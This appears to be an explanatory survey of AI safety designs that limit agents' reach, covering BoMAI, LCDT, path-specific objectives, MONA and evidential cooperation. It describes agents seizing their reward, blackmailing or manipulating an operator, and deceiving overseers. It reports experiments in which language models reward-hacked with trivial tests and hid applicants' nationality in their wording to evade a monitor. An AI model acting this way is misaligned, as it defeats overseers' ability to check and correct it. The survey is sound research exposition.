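Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed an agent around a missing causal path in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), and extended the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). They call the agent BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is a theoretical construction that no computer could run, but they hope engineers could carry its safety features over to practical systems.

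Cohen and his co-authors set out to stop a reinforcement learner from taking control of its own reward, which might be its best strategy. If it could overpower the people who supply the reward, it could give itself the maximum for the rest of its existence and would no longer need to do the task. They wanted an exception to the more general argument, which they take from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that agents with almost any goal will tend to seek power because power helps them achieve it.

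BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its actions are pieces of text on a screen. After each one, the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. While the door is closed, no information can leave the room. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again.

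The 2021 paper includes a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. The computer is set into the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. The authors think a nation or a large company could afford it.

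BoMAI is a myopic agent, because it chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode. It can't affect the outside world during the episode. It can do so after the operator leaves, because he remembers what he read, but by then he has given all the rewards for that episode. What he does outside may well change the rewards in the next episode, but BoMAI gives those rewards no weight. The design therefore depends on the episode ending before anything BoMAI causes outside can change the current episode's rewards.

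Most AI agents would have to learn this short horizon from training, but Cohen and colleagues build it into the calculation BoMAI uses to choose its actions. The horizon also limits how much reward BoMAI could gain by breaking out, since an episode of 100 steps can yield at most 100 units of reward.

### How BoMAI learns

BoMAI starts with a huge collection of world-models. Each is a program that takes the actions so far as input and gives probabilities for the next reply and reward. BoMAI assigns every model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as replies and rewards come in. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans the actions that would earn the most reward in that episode if the model were true.

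BoMAI plans with a single model and disregards the others, however much would be at stake if one of them were true. Unlike the sealed program, it would ignore a hidden cable that existed only in a model with a one-in-a-million probability. A small chance can still influence BoMAI if the model it plans with includes that chance.

A learner must sometimes try things out to discover what works, which is risky if some mistakes are irreversible. BoMAI instead hands whole episodes over to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator and chooses the actions in its place. The probability of doing so in a given episode is

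min(1, η × expected information gain)

where η is a constant. The expected information gain is a measure of how far BoMAI expects its beliefs to shift, both about the world and about how the mentor behaves, if it watches the mentor for an episode. As it learns, it has less to gain and calls on the mentor less often.

Cohen and colleagues prove four theorems about BoMAI's abilities, on the assumption that its models include the true one and that it gives some prior probability to the mentor's actual way of choosing. This assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives.

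The first theorem is that the squared probabilities of calling on the mentor, added up over all episodes, have a finite expected total. A constant probability, even 1%, would give an infinite total, so the probability has to shrink towards zero. It shrinks because BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and so has a finite amount to learn. Two further theorems show that BoMAI's predictions of what follows the mentor's actions and its own become as accurate as possible. These results imply the fourth theorem, that in the long run BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's. The paper speculates that it would be far higher, because BoMAI would draw every conclusion its observations supported.

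None of the theorems specifies a date. The bound on the first total is η times the entropy of the prior (its initial uncertainty), divided by the product of the prior probabilities of the true world-model and the mentor's true policy. A model of the entire world would have a tiny prior probability, so the bound is finite but could be extremely large.

### Why a correct diagram is not enough

The sealed-room diagram describes the real situation, but BoMAI acts on a model it has to learn. Learning to predict accurately doesn't determine which model it will use. Its predictions become accurate for actions that it or the mentor actually takes, and two models can agree about all of those while disagreeing about an action nobody has tried.

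Cohen and colleagues give an example of such a disagreement. In one model, the reward is the number the operator enters. In another, it is the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models fit the evidence equally well. An agent using the second model might wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting some process, after he left the room, that would end with someone changing the cell. For this agent, the outside world lies on a path to reward, even though the actual room and rules are the same. Cohen and colleagues conclude that one can't infer that an agent will behave nicely from the "nice" properties of its diagram.

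One design tries to solve the problem through its prior over world-models. Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It has two tapes for working memory, one of fixed length and one unlimited. During an episode, the machine can work only with the fixed-length tape. Between episodes, it can also use the unlimited one, but it can't output replies or rewards.

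If events outside have no bearing on the rewards of the current episode, such a machine can wait until the episode is over to compute them on the unlimited tape. The outside world is effectively frozen in its model during the episode. But if a model makes the reward depend on what the operator does after he leaves, it must compute those events on the short tape before it outputs the reward.

The prior penalises models for the memory they use during an episode. Each additional cell on the short tape multiplies a model's prior probability by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is one in a thousand, a model that needs ten more cells than another has a prior probability 10³⁰ times smaller, other things being equal. Penalising program length might not have worked as well, since a program that applies the same physics everywhere could be shorter than one that treats the room as special.

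Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards correspond to some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events influenced by the episode's actions. The number the operator enters is such a feature. Their safety theorem also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model. The intuition is that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

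The proof combines three facts. BoMAI's selected model eventually becomes accurate. By the assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. If the penalty is harsh enough, then from some episode onwards the selected model will probably need no more memory than the true one. So it will probably be benign from then on, and the probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0. For any particular β, some chance of failure may remain, and the theorem doesn't determine how small β should be. A harsher penalty also lowers the prior probability of the true model, which needs memory too, and this weakens the guarantee about how soon BoMAI can do without the mentor.

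The authors made a preliminary check of the memory assumption with data from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. For each of ten environments, they found the smallest neural network among the leaderboard programs that scored above the median. They measured a network's size by the width of its widest hidden layer, and an environment's size by how many numbers describe its state. Larger environments tended to need larger networks. A pendulum described by 3 numbers needed a width of 8, and a two-legged walker described by 24 numbers needed 400. But the pattern was loose. A car on a hill, described by only 2 numbers, needed 20, and a harder course for the same walker needed 1,600.

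This is weak support. These networks had to act well in their environments, not predict everything in them. The check also compares unrelated environments, whereas the assumption concerns one environment (the room) and a larger one that contains it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing an environment with a larger one containing it would be a better test, and that they had found no data for it. They present the check as a demonstration that the assumption can be tested.

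### What could still go wrong in the room

The safety theorem covers only what happens eventually, so Cohen and colleagues give an informal argument for the early episodes. They expect BoMAI to learn very soon that it gets no more reward once the door opens, particularly if the mentor demonstrates this. Learning enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there should take much longer, because BoMAI never observes that world directly. BoMAI should therefore learn about the reward before it gains the dangerous knowledge.

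Even with a benign model, BoMAI has a motive to influence the operator while he is in the room, because the operator decides its reward. He will reward an answer that convinces him, whether or not it is correct. The BoMAI paper describes this as a problem that people could fix by trial and error. For example, operators could ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument that it will fail in the next. The paper also suggests putting two AI agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early.

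They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward, and because it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat after getting the reward. Their main reply is that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator. He could prevent the damage by doing nothing once he left, so BoMAI could hardly make the threat credible.

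That reply works for an operator who recognises a threat and is free to ignore everything he has read. But an operator who asks BoMAI for a cancer treatment, for example, wants to use the answer. BoMAI's text can affect both the outside world and the reward, so in Carey's terms the diagram allows an impact incentive even though it rules out an instrumental control incentive. If a treatment impressed the operator, BoMAI would earn the same reward whether it cured patients or poisoned them.

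### An AI that optimises an abstract world

Other proposals keep the real world out of the agent's goal. The essay *AI cure this fake person's fake cancer* describes an AI that exists in the real world but makes decisions about an abstract one. Its designers describe in great detail a room containing a person with cancer, and the AI looks for a way to cure that person. If the description is detailed enough, doctors could probably adapt the cure to real patients. If it isn't, the designers could vary the imaginary patients and types of cancer and look for an approach that works across all of them.

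Alex Mennen's proposal puts the AI inside the abstract world as well. The designers define a small toy world with physics much like ours, containing an AI that runs on idealised hardware and tries to give the rest of the toy world some desired property. People simulate this world on a real computer, watch what the AI builds and copy anything useful. The toy world is a mathematical object whose definition settles everything that happens in it, so nothing the spectators do can change it, just as a mistake in someone's arithmetic can't change the sum of two numbers.

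A critic objected that the AI might still want more computing power. It could persuade the spectators to give it a bigger computer so that it could think harder, without changing the toy world it was trying to optimise. To prevent this, the critic argued, the AI would have to want the result of running itself with no modifications or extra computing power, which seemed very hard to arrange. The disagreement is about which thing has the goal. The critic had in mind a program on a physical computer, which may well have a use for more hardware.

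Mennen replied that he meant the AI in the mathematical object, which contains no human spectators or spare computers. Trying to manipulate spectators there would only waste computing power, so the AI would discard any such plan it considered. In an accurate simulation of the object, the AI would discard the plan too. The AI on the physical computer might be able to get more hardware and tamper with the simulation, but this would only make the simulation inaccurate. The critic found the idea clearer after this explanation but wasn't sure it had changed any beliefs.

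The reply is sound for an AI whose designers have specified its goal and its picture of itself mathematically, but it is less reassuring for an AI that learns its goal from training. As long as the simulation runs correctly, the toy world as its designers defined it and the toy world as the computer stores it are identical, so training gives the AI no reason to care about one rather than the other. An AI that cared about the stored version would have a use for the real computer and the people who run it. BoMAI faced the same ambiguity between the reward that the operator enters and the reward in the memory cell.

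Commenters on the proposal also doubted that the simulation would stay sealed. One pointed out that a fairly weak AI had once built a radio receiver by accident, and thought a toy world would probably leak in ways its designers hadn't noticed. Others questioned how useful the results would be, since people who design things rely on a lot of common sense that they can't easily put into words, and a toy world would leave most of it out. Mennen accepted that this would limit what people could learn from the AI, but thought many engineering problems need no more physics than we can already write down.

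## Agents built to ignore effects they do have

Isolation can fail, and a useful agent usually has to affect people. Some researchers have therefore tried to design agents that act as if they cannot affect part of the world, even though they can. BoMAI already treated later episodes this way. Its text could change them, but it gave their rewards no weight.

### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) uses a simple game to show when a short horizon works. In each episode, an agent can press a button that gives it 1 unit of reward in that episode but takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares equally about all its episodes doesn't press the button, but Xu and Hubinger want an agent that does. They worry about an AI that behaves well during training so that people will deploy it, and then pursues some other goal. Such an AI gives up reward now to get more later, as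 does an agent that doesn't press the button.

A reader objected that episodes in reinforcement learning aren't supposed to affect each other. The reply was that the button links them deliberately, to show whether an agent cares about later episodes. If episodes are independent, an agent that does may behave exactly like one that doesn't.

A myopic causal agent presses the button. Its reward depends on its own action and on what the agent in the previous episode did:

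| | Previous agent left the button alone | Previous agent pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 1 | −9 |
| Leave alone | 0 | −10 |

The previous episode is over, so the agent cannot change which column it is in, and pressing is better by 1 in both columns. Pressing does harm the next episode, but the agent gives that harm no weight.

An agent that reasons about its copies may leave the button alone, even if it is just as myopic. The same program ran in the previous episode and probably made the same choice. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence of the earlier one, it expects 0 from leaving the button alone and −9 from pressing it. As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the match needn't be perfect, and leaving the button alone is better if the two choices agree with a probability above 0.55.

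The essay *IID vs Myopia* describes the same problem more generally. It represents an agent's horizon by the weight each decision gives each reward. An absolutely myopic agent counts only the reward immediately after each decision, while an episodically myopic agent counts every reward in the same episode. These weights stop describing the agent's behaviour if it can in effect bargain with itself at other times, because it will then make its decisions for their common benefit. A designer who wants myopia therefore has to avoid decision theories that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

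Myopia also does not determine the agent's goal. A myopic agent could have the short-term goal of not pressing the button. Xu and Hubinger accept that some myopic goal fits any sequence of actions, so myopia alone is never enough to show that an agent is safe. They doubt that training would often produce such contrived goals.

### Five requirements for a limited decision theory

Xu and Hubinger suggest giving agents a "dumb decision theory" and list five things it should make an agent do. An agent that uses causal decision theory does most of them.

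| Requirement | Does CDT meet it? |
|---|---|
| Always defect against copies of itself, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Yes |
| Always try to cheat on acausal trades | Yes |
| Never reason about anthropic uncertainty | Perhaps |
| Never accept a counterfactual mugging | Yes |
| Never turn itself into, or create, an agent with a different kind of decision theory | No |

An acausal trade is an exchange between agents that cannot affect each other, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. A causal agent wants the other agent to predict that it will keep the bargain, but gains nothing by keeping it.

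In a counterfactual mugging, an agent is asked to pay because, had things gone differently, a predictor would have rewarded it for being the kind of agent that pays. Xu and Hubinger's version has two buttons. The first ends the game and gives the agent 1 unit. The second takes 1 unit from it and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. The agent might press the second button if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. A causal agent that is sure it already exists presses the first button.

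Anthropic uncertainty is uncertainty about which of several possible situations one is in, or which of several copies one is. Xu and Hubinger want agents without it, which "always think they know who they are", but a commenter pointed out that an agent could be quite sure it was in a simulation. Designers need the agent to hold a much more specific belief, roughly that humans made it and no other intelligence arranged those humans. The commenter doubted that anyone could control an AI's beliefs so precisely, and guessed that meeting all five requirements would be about as hard as aligning the AI.

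Causal decision theory fails the last requirement because a causal agent may expect to do better if it rewrites itself to follow another theory.

### LCDT

A causal agent with a longer horizon may deceive people because deception causes it to get more reward later. One could shorten the horizon, but nobody knows what length would keep the agent useful without giving it time to deceive. Shimi and Hubinger (2021) propose a different restriction in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, where the L stands for "lonely". Because deception is hard to define, they try to rule out something broader that includes it. An LCDT agent chooses as if its action could not influence any other agent's decisions or its own later ones.

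Suppose a robot wants to go through a door that a person could open for it. It can ask the person or stay silent. An LCDT robot would decide as follows.

1. It starts with a causal model in which the decisions of agents are marked. Here the person's decision about the door is marked.
2. It follows each path from its own decision to another marked decision and cuts the last link. The robot still expects the person to hear its question, but treats hearing it as having no effect on what the person does.
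3. It replaces the missing influence with a fixed prior over its own action. Suppose the person would open the door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.1 otherwise, and the robot's prior gives a probability of 0.2 to asking. The robot then uses 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 as the probability that the door will open, whether it asks or not.
4. It chooses the best action in the edited model, just as an ordinary causal agent would.

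If getting through the door is worth 10 units and asking subtracts 0.1, the robot values asking at 2.5 and silence at 2.6, so it stays silent. An ordinary causal agent would ask, because it would value asking at 8.9 and silence at 1. In the edited model, the person's decision adds the same amount to both options and cancels out, as the unreachable town did for the sealed program.

The robot makes these cuts only when it is choosing an action. The rest of the time, it can learn how people really respond to it and keep an accurate model of them.

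Shimi and Hubinger test LCDT on a problem they call iterated imitation, in which an agent tries to match a person's actions over several rounds. In every round but the last, the agent knows what the person will do. If the agent gets all of those rounds wrong, the person copies it in the last round, so a match is certain. Otherwise, the person acts at random in the last round.

Suppose there are ten rounds, with a match worth 1 unit in each of the first nine and 100 in the last. An agent that matches the person in the first nine rounds can expect 9 + 0.5 × 100 = 59 units, while one that deliberately fails them gets 100. Causal and evidential agents therefore both fail the early rounds on purpose. An LCDT agent cuts the links from its early actions to its own later decisions and to the person's final choice, so it sees no effect on the last round. It matches in each early round because a match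 is worth 1 unit and a miss 0. This loses it 41 expected units, but Shimi and Hubinger want this behaviour because they are trying to prevent agents from failing now to gain later.

### What LCDT gives up

An LCDT agent has no reason to ask for help, and it can't learn from a person's approval in the usual way. Koen Holtman, who works on related agent designs, pointed out that if a person in the agent's environment supplies the reward, the agent will consider all its actions equally good. If a sensor supplies the reward, LCDT may work well, and the agent will have less reason to manipulate bystanders. Holtman also connected the method to incentive diagrams, since cutting the links from the agent's decision to other agents' decisions removes its instrumental control incentive over them.

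Shimi and Hubinger therefore want to use LCDT mainly for imitation. If a person will choose one action with probability 3/4 and another with probability 1/4, the agent should choose the more likely one. The agent can do this without influencing the person, so there is no link to cut. They have in mind an agent that imitates HCH, an idealised system in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated people, who can consult further simulated people.

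The protection disappears if the model doesn't mark a person as an agent. A detailed model might represent someone as a collection of cells, none of which is an agent by itself, and the LCDT agent would then be free to deceive that person. One commenter imagined an AI that believed it could never influence an agent but had found some useful inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets", meaning people. Shimi and Hubinger hope that capable models will learn the concept of an agent anyway. They also suggest training the AI to copy the human habit of seeing agents in too many places. Marking too many things as agents makes the AI less capable, but that is safer than missing one.

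### Burned kites and rewired buttons

The longest argument in the comments on LCDT was about an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn a kite that someone is flying. The person can move the kite left, move it right or wave their arms angrily. Without the kite, they can only wave their arms. If the agent's prior probability of burning the kite is 0.1, then even when it considers burning the kite, it has to assume a 0.9 chance that the person will still be able to fly it. The commenter who raised the example argued that almost any action changes what other people can do, so the agent must either believe that its actions do nothing or use a model that contradicts itself.

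Holtman replied that the model would still produce an answer, in which the person mimes flying a kite that is no longer there. He agreed that strange models could lead to strange or dangerous actions. Hubinger accepted the incoherence and asked what harm it would do, given that it arises only when the agent chooses and doesn't affect its learning. The commenter suggested that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it would assume its later self would act the same way regardless. More generally, it would accept any amount of harm for a tiny gain elsewhere, as long as the harm came about through other agents' decisions.

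Hubinger answered that LCDT is meant to prevent deception, not to make an agent's goals good. If an LCDT agent is going to delete itself, it will do so during training, where people can see and correct it. An agent that behaves well in training would do so for some reason other than to mislead its overseers. This position is coherent, but it leaves most of the work undone, because someone must still find a version that behaves well.

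The commenter then questioned whether LCDT would work even for imitation. An efficient simulation of people probably has agents inside it, and an LCDT agent would misjudge any adjustment to the simulation whose effects passed through those agents. Hubinger agreed that this was a concern. He thought that requiring the agent to simulate people without creating agents might be safer, but that doing so efficiently might be impossible.

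An LCDT agent can also interfere with the consequences of a decision without influencing the decision. Suppose a person is choosing between buttons A and B, and the agent swaps the wires so that each button does what the other did. LCDT keeps the link from the agent to the wires, because wires aren't agents. Shimi replied that the agent would have no motive to hide the swap, so overseers could catch it. The commenter noted that the agent would also have no motive to reveal it.

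The fixed prior can also affect what an LCDT agent does. The agent might start building a factory if, under its prior, its later self would probably finish the job, since the path from its action to the finished factory doesn't have to run through anyone's decision. Its plans can therefore reach far into the future, and another commenter objected that this wasn't really myopia. Shimi said that it was a selective form of myopia.

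### Removing the value of chosen paths

LCDT cuts every link into another agent's decision. A designer may want to protect something more specific, such as a user's political opinions, while leaving the agent free to influence whether the user enjoys the service. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a method for this. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it.

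Write Z for the delicate part, a for the action the agent is considering and d for some default action. An ordinary agent ranks a by the reward it would get from a together with whatever a does to Z. Under a path-specific objective, the agent ranks a by

E[U(a, Z(d))]

where Z(d) is what the delicate part would have been under the default. The agent can still affect Z, but it gets no credit for the reward it gains by doing so. Rewarding a recommender for the clicks it would have got from a user with unchanged opinions is a special case.

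In the paper's first example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent does so. If the person's position is delicate and the default is that they stay where they are, the agent values the short way at 0 even after a push, so it takes the long way. The agent still responds to the person's actual position. If they fall in for some other reason, the default for the next decision has them in the river, and the agent takes the short way.

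The designer has to work out what Z would have been. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest predicting it under a policy the designer trusts, extrapolating how it tends to change by itself, or assuming that it stays the same. All three require the designer to know the causal graph and to observe the delicate part, which is difficult if that part is somebody's beliefs. Experiments alone generally can't determine the quantity the agent should maximise, except for effects within a single time step, but a designer can calculate it in a simulation.

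A second experiment shows why the region may still change. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, recommenders earned reward for clicks, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate. All three ways of setting the default made preferences drift less than ordinary training did, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more by showing users the same topics repeatedly.

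Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate part of the world makes the agent safe only if that part is also stable, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. The researchers compare a stable part to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut through any amount of fumbling. They think political opinions may be fairly stable, because people already encounter many different influences. But opinions could prove unstable if the content that a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise her.

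### Training on approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train language models with a short horizon, using a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want, even when the designers can't detect it. For example, an early step might weaken the check that determines a later reward.

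Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the reward for that step plus the rewards expected in all later steps. MONA adjusts it to increase

reward for this step + approval for this step

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are a good idea. In terms of incentive diagrams, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the present step's state and reward, but not over later ones.

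The researchers compared the two methods in three environments. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness, and the code earned reward for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. It got a high reward, but its code did badly on good tests it had never seen. With MONA, the model got a lower reward, but its code did better on the unseen tests.

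In another environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than it should have been able to without knowing the nationality, and the monitor rarely caught it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. It had learned to hide the nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made no difference.

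The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for neural-network agents from the original project's data. Ordinary training produced reward hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

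These results depend on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the copy's score as approval for the summary, so the reward again depended on the summary's actual consequences. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

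In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of the lead researchers, why the MONA model hadn't written trivial tests too, since those were also correct. Lindner thought it was mainly because the grading model rated thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this a fair imitation of a human overseer, who would find trivial tests odd without knowing what was wrong with them. So MONA requires the overseer to prefer the honest alternative to a hack's opening move, but not to recognise the hack. Filan worried about overseers who can foresee that a plan will succeed but not that it will do so by bad means. Lindner agreed that a prediction market might make this mistake, but thought such cases were unlikely in general.

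### The cost in capability

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward, because MONA doesn't maximise the total. The agent also won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a surprising and brilliant move that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. They think MONA would have had great difficulty producing it. Filan, who follows computer Go, wasn't so sure, because expert commentators seemed to see some sense in the move after it was played.

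MONA can still produce agents that are better than their overseers, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after it, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. In 2025 they nevertheless advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still usually detect and fix reward hacking in them.

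Good approval may be hard to obtain. In the main Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval was calculated from how valuable each move was to an agent that behaved as intended. Heath replaced this calculation with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of the resulting agents never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, so longer training might improve them or bring the hacking back.

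MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. Some of the programming agents wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. A myopic agent may also carry out a longer hack by chance if each step looks good at the time. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add in a blog post about the work that a trained model may have goals that differ from its reward. Such a model could take an action now because it would commit its later selves to those goals, even though MONA had given it no incentive to do so.

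## The evidential view: acts as news about places one cannot affect

A causal agent ignores a disconnected region because it assigns the same probabilities to what happens there whichever action it considers. An evidential agent conditions those probabilities on the action. It may therefore act for the sake of a region it knows it cannot influence, if the act would be good news about what happens there.

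### Why the far term no longer cancels

Divide the agent's utility, as before, into a near term N and a far term F, with K standing for a dependency hypothesis. The evidential value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(K | a) · N(K, a) + Σ P(K | a) · F(K)

The second sum now contains a. When the agent compares a with another action b, the difference between their far terms is

Σ [P(K | a) − P(K | b)] · F(K)

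The region does not affect the choice if the two actions are equally good news about it. Otherwise it does, and the more the agent has at stake there, the larger the effect.

The program in the sealed machine could solve 20 problems, or solve 19 and write the town a message that nobody would receive. Suppose the townspeople wrote the program, and careful people are more likely both to write programs that leave messages and to run a prosperous town. The program therefore puts the town's chance of prospering at 0.301 if it writes the message and 0.300 if it doesn't. If the town's prospering is worth 1,000,000 units to it and a problem is worth 1, the message is worth 1,000 units as news, so an evidential program gives up one problem to write it. A causal program would also write the message for a one-in-a-million rise in the town's chance, but only if the message caused the rise.

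This seems a foolish reason to write a message. Evidential reasoning looks more sensible when the agent's connection to the region is someone there who thinks the same way.

### Twins far apart

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating takes 1 unit from the agent, and the twin's cooperation gives it 2. These two amounts produce all four payoffs in the earlier table. For example, the agent gets 2 − 1 = 1 if both cooperate. The near term is therefore −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the far term is 2 if the twin cooperates. An evidential agent cooperates if

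2 · [P(twin cooperates | I cooperate) − P(twin cooperates | I defect)] > 1

so the difference between the two probabilities must be more than one half. If the choices match with probability m, whichever choice the agent makes, the difference is m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1, which is more than one half when m is above three quarters, as before. For a causal agent the difference is always zero, so it defects even if m is 1.

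A good record of matching isn't enough by itself to make an evidential agent cooperate with its twin. Suppose both nearly always defect, and the twin's chance of cooperating is 0.10 if the agent cooperates and 0.05 if it defects. Their choices will match more than 90% of the time, but the agent still defects because cooperating would be only slightly good news about the twin's choice.

The evidentialist's case is most persuasive with exact copies of software. Suppose an AI program that involves no randomness is copied, and the two programs run far apart on identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself. They choose so close together in time that even light could not carry news of one choice to the other program before it chooses. Unless a computer malfunctions, both will do the same thing, so they will either both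 get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. Likewise, if one program writes a word on its simulated whiteboard, the same word appears on the other's, and neither program could make the boards differ even if it were offered $10 million to do so.

A causal program takes the $1,000. If it assigns a 1% chance to its copy sending the million, it values sending at $10,000 and taking at $11,000. Evidentialists object that nobody who understood the situation would expect $10,000 from sending, since a program that sends always receives a million. A causalist can reply that the figures compare what the program would get from each action while holding the copy's action fixed, and are not forecasts. On that comparison, taking always adds $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist can also complain that the predictor rewards irrational people, but that complaint isn't available here because the only other party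 is a program with the same code.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theoretical framework for agents that learn alongside one another. In it, an agent cooperates with its copy because it correctly expects the copy to make the same decision. This reasoning becomes less certain as the two programs diverge. Their decisions may still be strongly correlated despite copying errors or slightly different inputs, but the agent must estimate how strongly. For instance, if one program sees a light indicating that the other has already chosen, their inputs differ, and its choice after seeing the light may be only weak evidence of what the other chose without it.

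### Benefit and harm

Correlation can as easily make an evidential agent dangerous to a region as helpful to it. Leslie's stone-thrower wanted his double to kill a bird. Suppose throwing a stone takes 1 unit of effort, the distant bird's death is worth 5 units to him, and his double throws with probability 0.9 if he throws and 0.1 if he doesn't. Throwing is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 units as news, which exceeds the effort, so he throws. Someone with the same double who valued the distant bird's life at 5 units would not throw, even if he got 3 units of entertainment from throwing.

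The direction also depends on what the agent takes its choice to indicate. If the double tends to do the opposite, both people should reverse their choices, provided nothing nearby matters more to them:

| | Double tends to do the same | Double tends to do the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wants the distant bird to live | Doesn't throw | Throws |
| Agent wants the distant bird to die | Throws | Doesn't throw |

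In each case, the agent changes its behaviour where it can have an effect, so birds near it are also at risk. Sealing an evidential agent in a room could stop it from reaching anything outside, but its concern for distant places could still influence what it did inside.

### Cooperation across a very large universe

Exact copies of us may be rare, but a large enough universe would contain a great many agents whose choices are weakly correlated with ours. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that this gives us reason to help agents with other values, because we can then expect them to help us.

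He starts with a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must answer C or D without conferring. Answering C gives each of the other players $2, while answering D gives the player $5. Everyone gets $38 if all twenty answer C, but only $5 if all twenty answer D. Yet whatever the others do, each player gets $5 more by answering D. Hofstadter used "superrationality" for the idea that similar thinkers should answer C here because they can expect to reach the same answer.

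An evidential player answers C if doing so raises each other player's chance of answering C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 other players, a quarter of a percentage point is enough. Oesterheld extends this to a universe in which 99.99% of agents have choices uncorrelated with ours. If a billion others remain, and our cooperating raises each one's chance of cooperating by 1 percentage point, we should expect 10 million more to cooperate. He distinguishes this from gambling on a tiny chance of an enormous reward. If the agents decide mostly independently of one another, many small chances make it nearly certain that some will cooperate. This assumes that their choices are correlated with ours. If they aren't, our cooperating doesn't raise any of their chances.

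Cooperation benefits agents only if they have different values and can do something for one another. Suppose one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. It can produce 1 more unit of what it wants, or build a happy and interesting society worth 100 units to agents elsewhere. Another agent cares about art, already has plenty of it, and could relieve a great deal of suffering nearby using few resources. Neither can affect the other, but if each treats its own decision as evidence about the other's, both will help, and both will be better off by their own standards.

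Oesterheld calculates when an agent should help others in an idealised case where n agents make perfectly correlated choices. Each can produce b units for itself or g units for each of k agents chosen at random. If they all choose to help, each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from each of the n choices, so it expects n × (k/n) × g = k × g units. Helping is therefore better when k × g exceeds b. With k = 1, an agent should help a stranger whenever it can do more for the stranger than for itself, so its own values get no priority.

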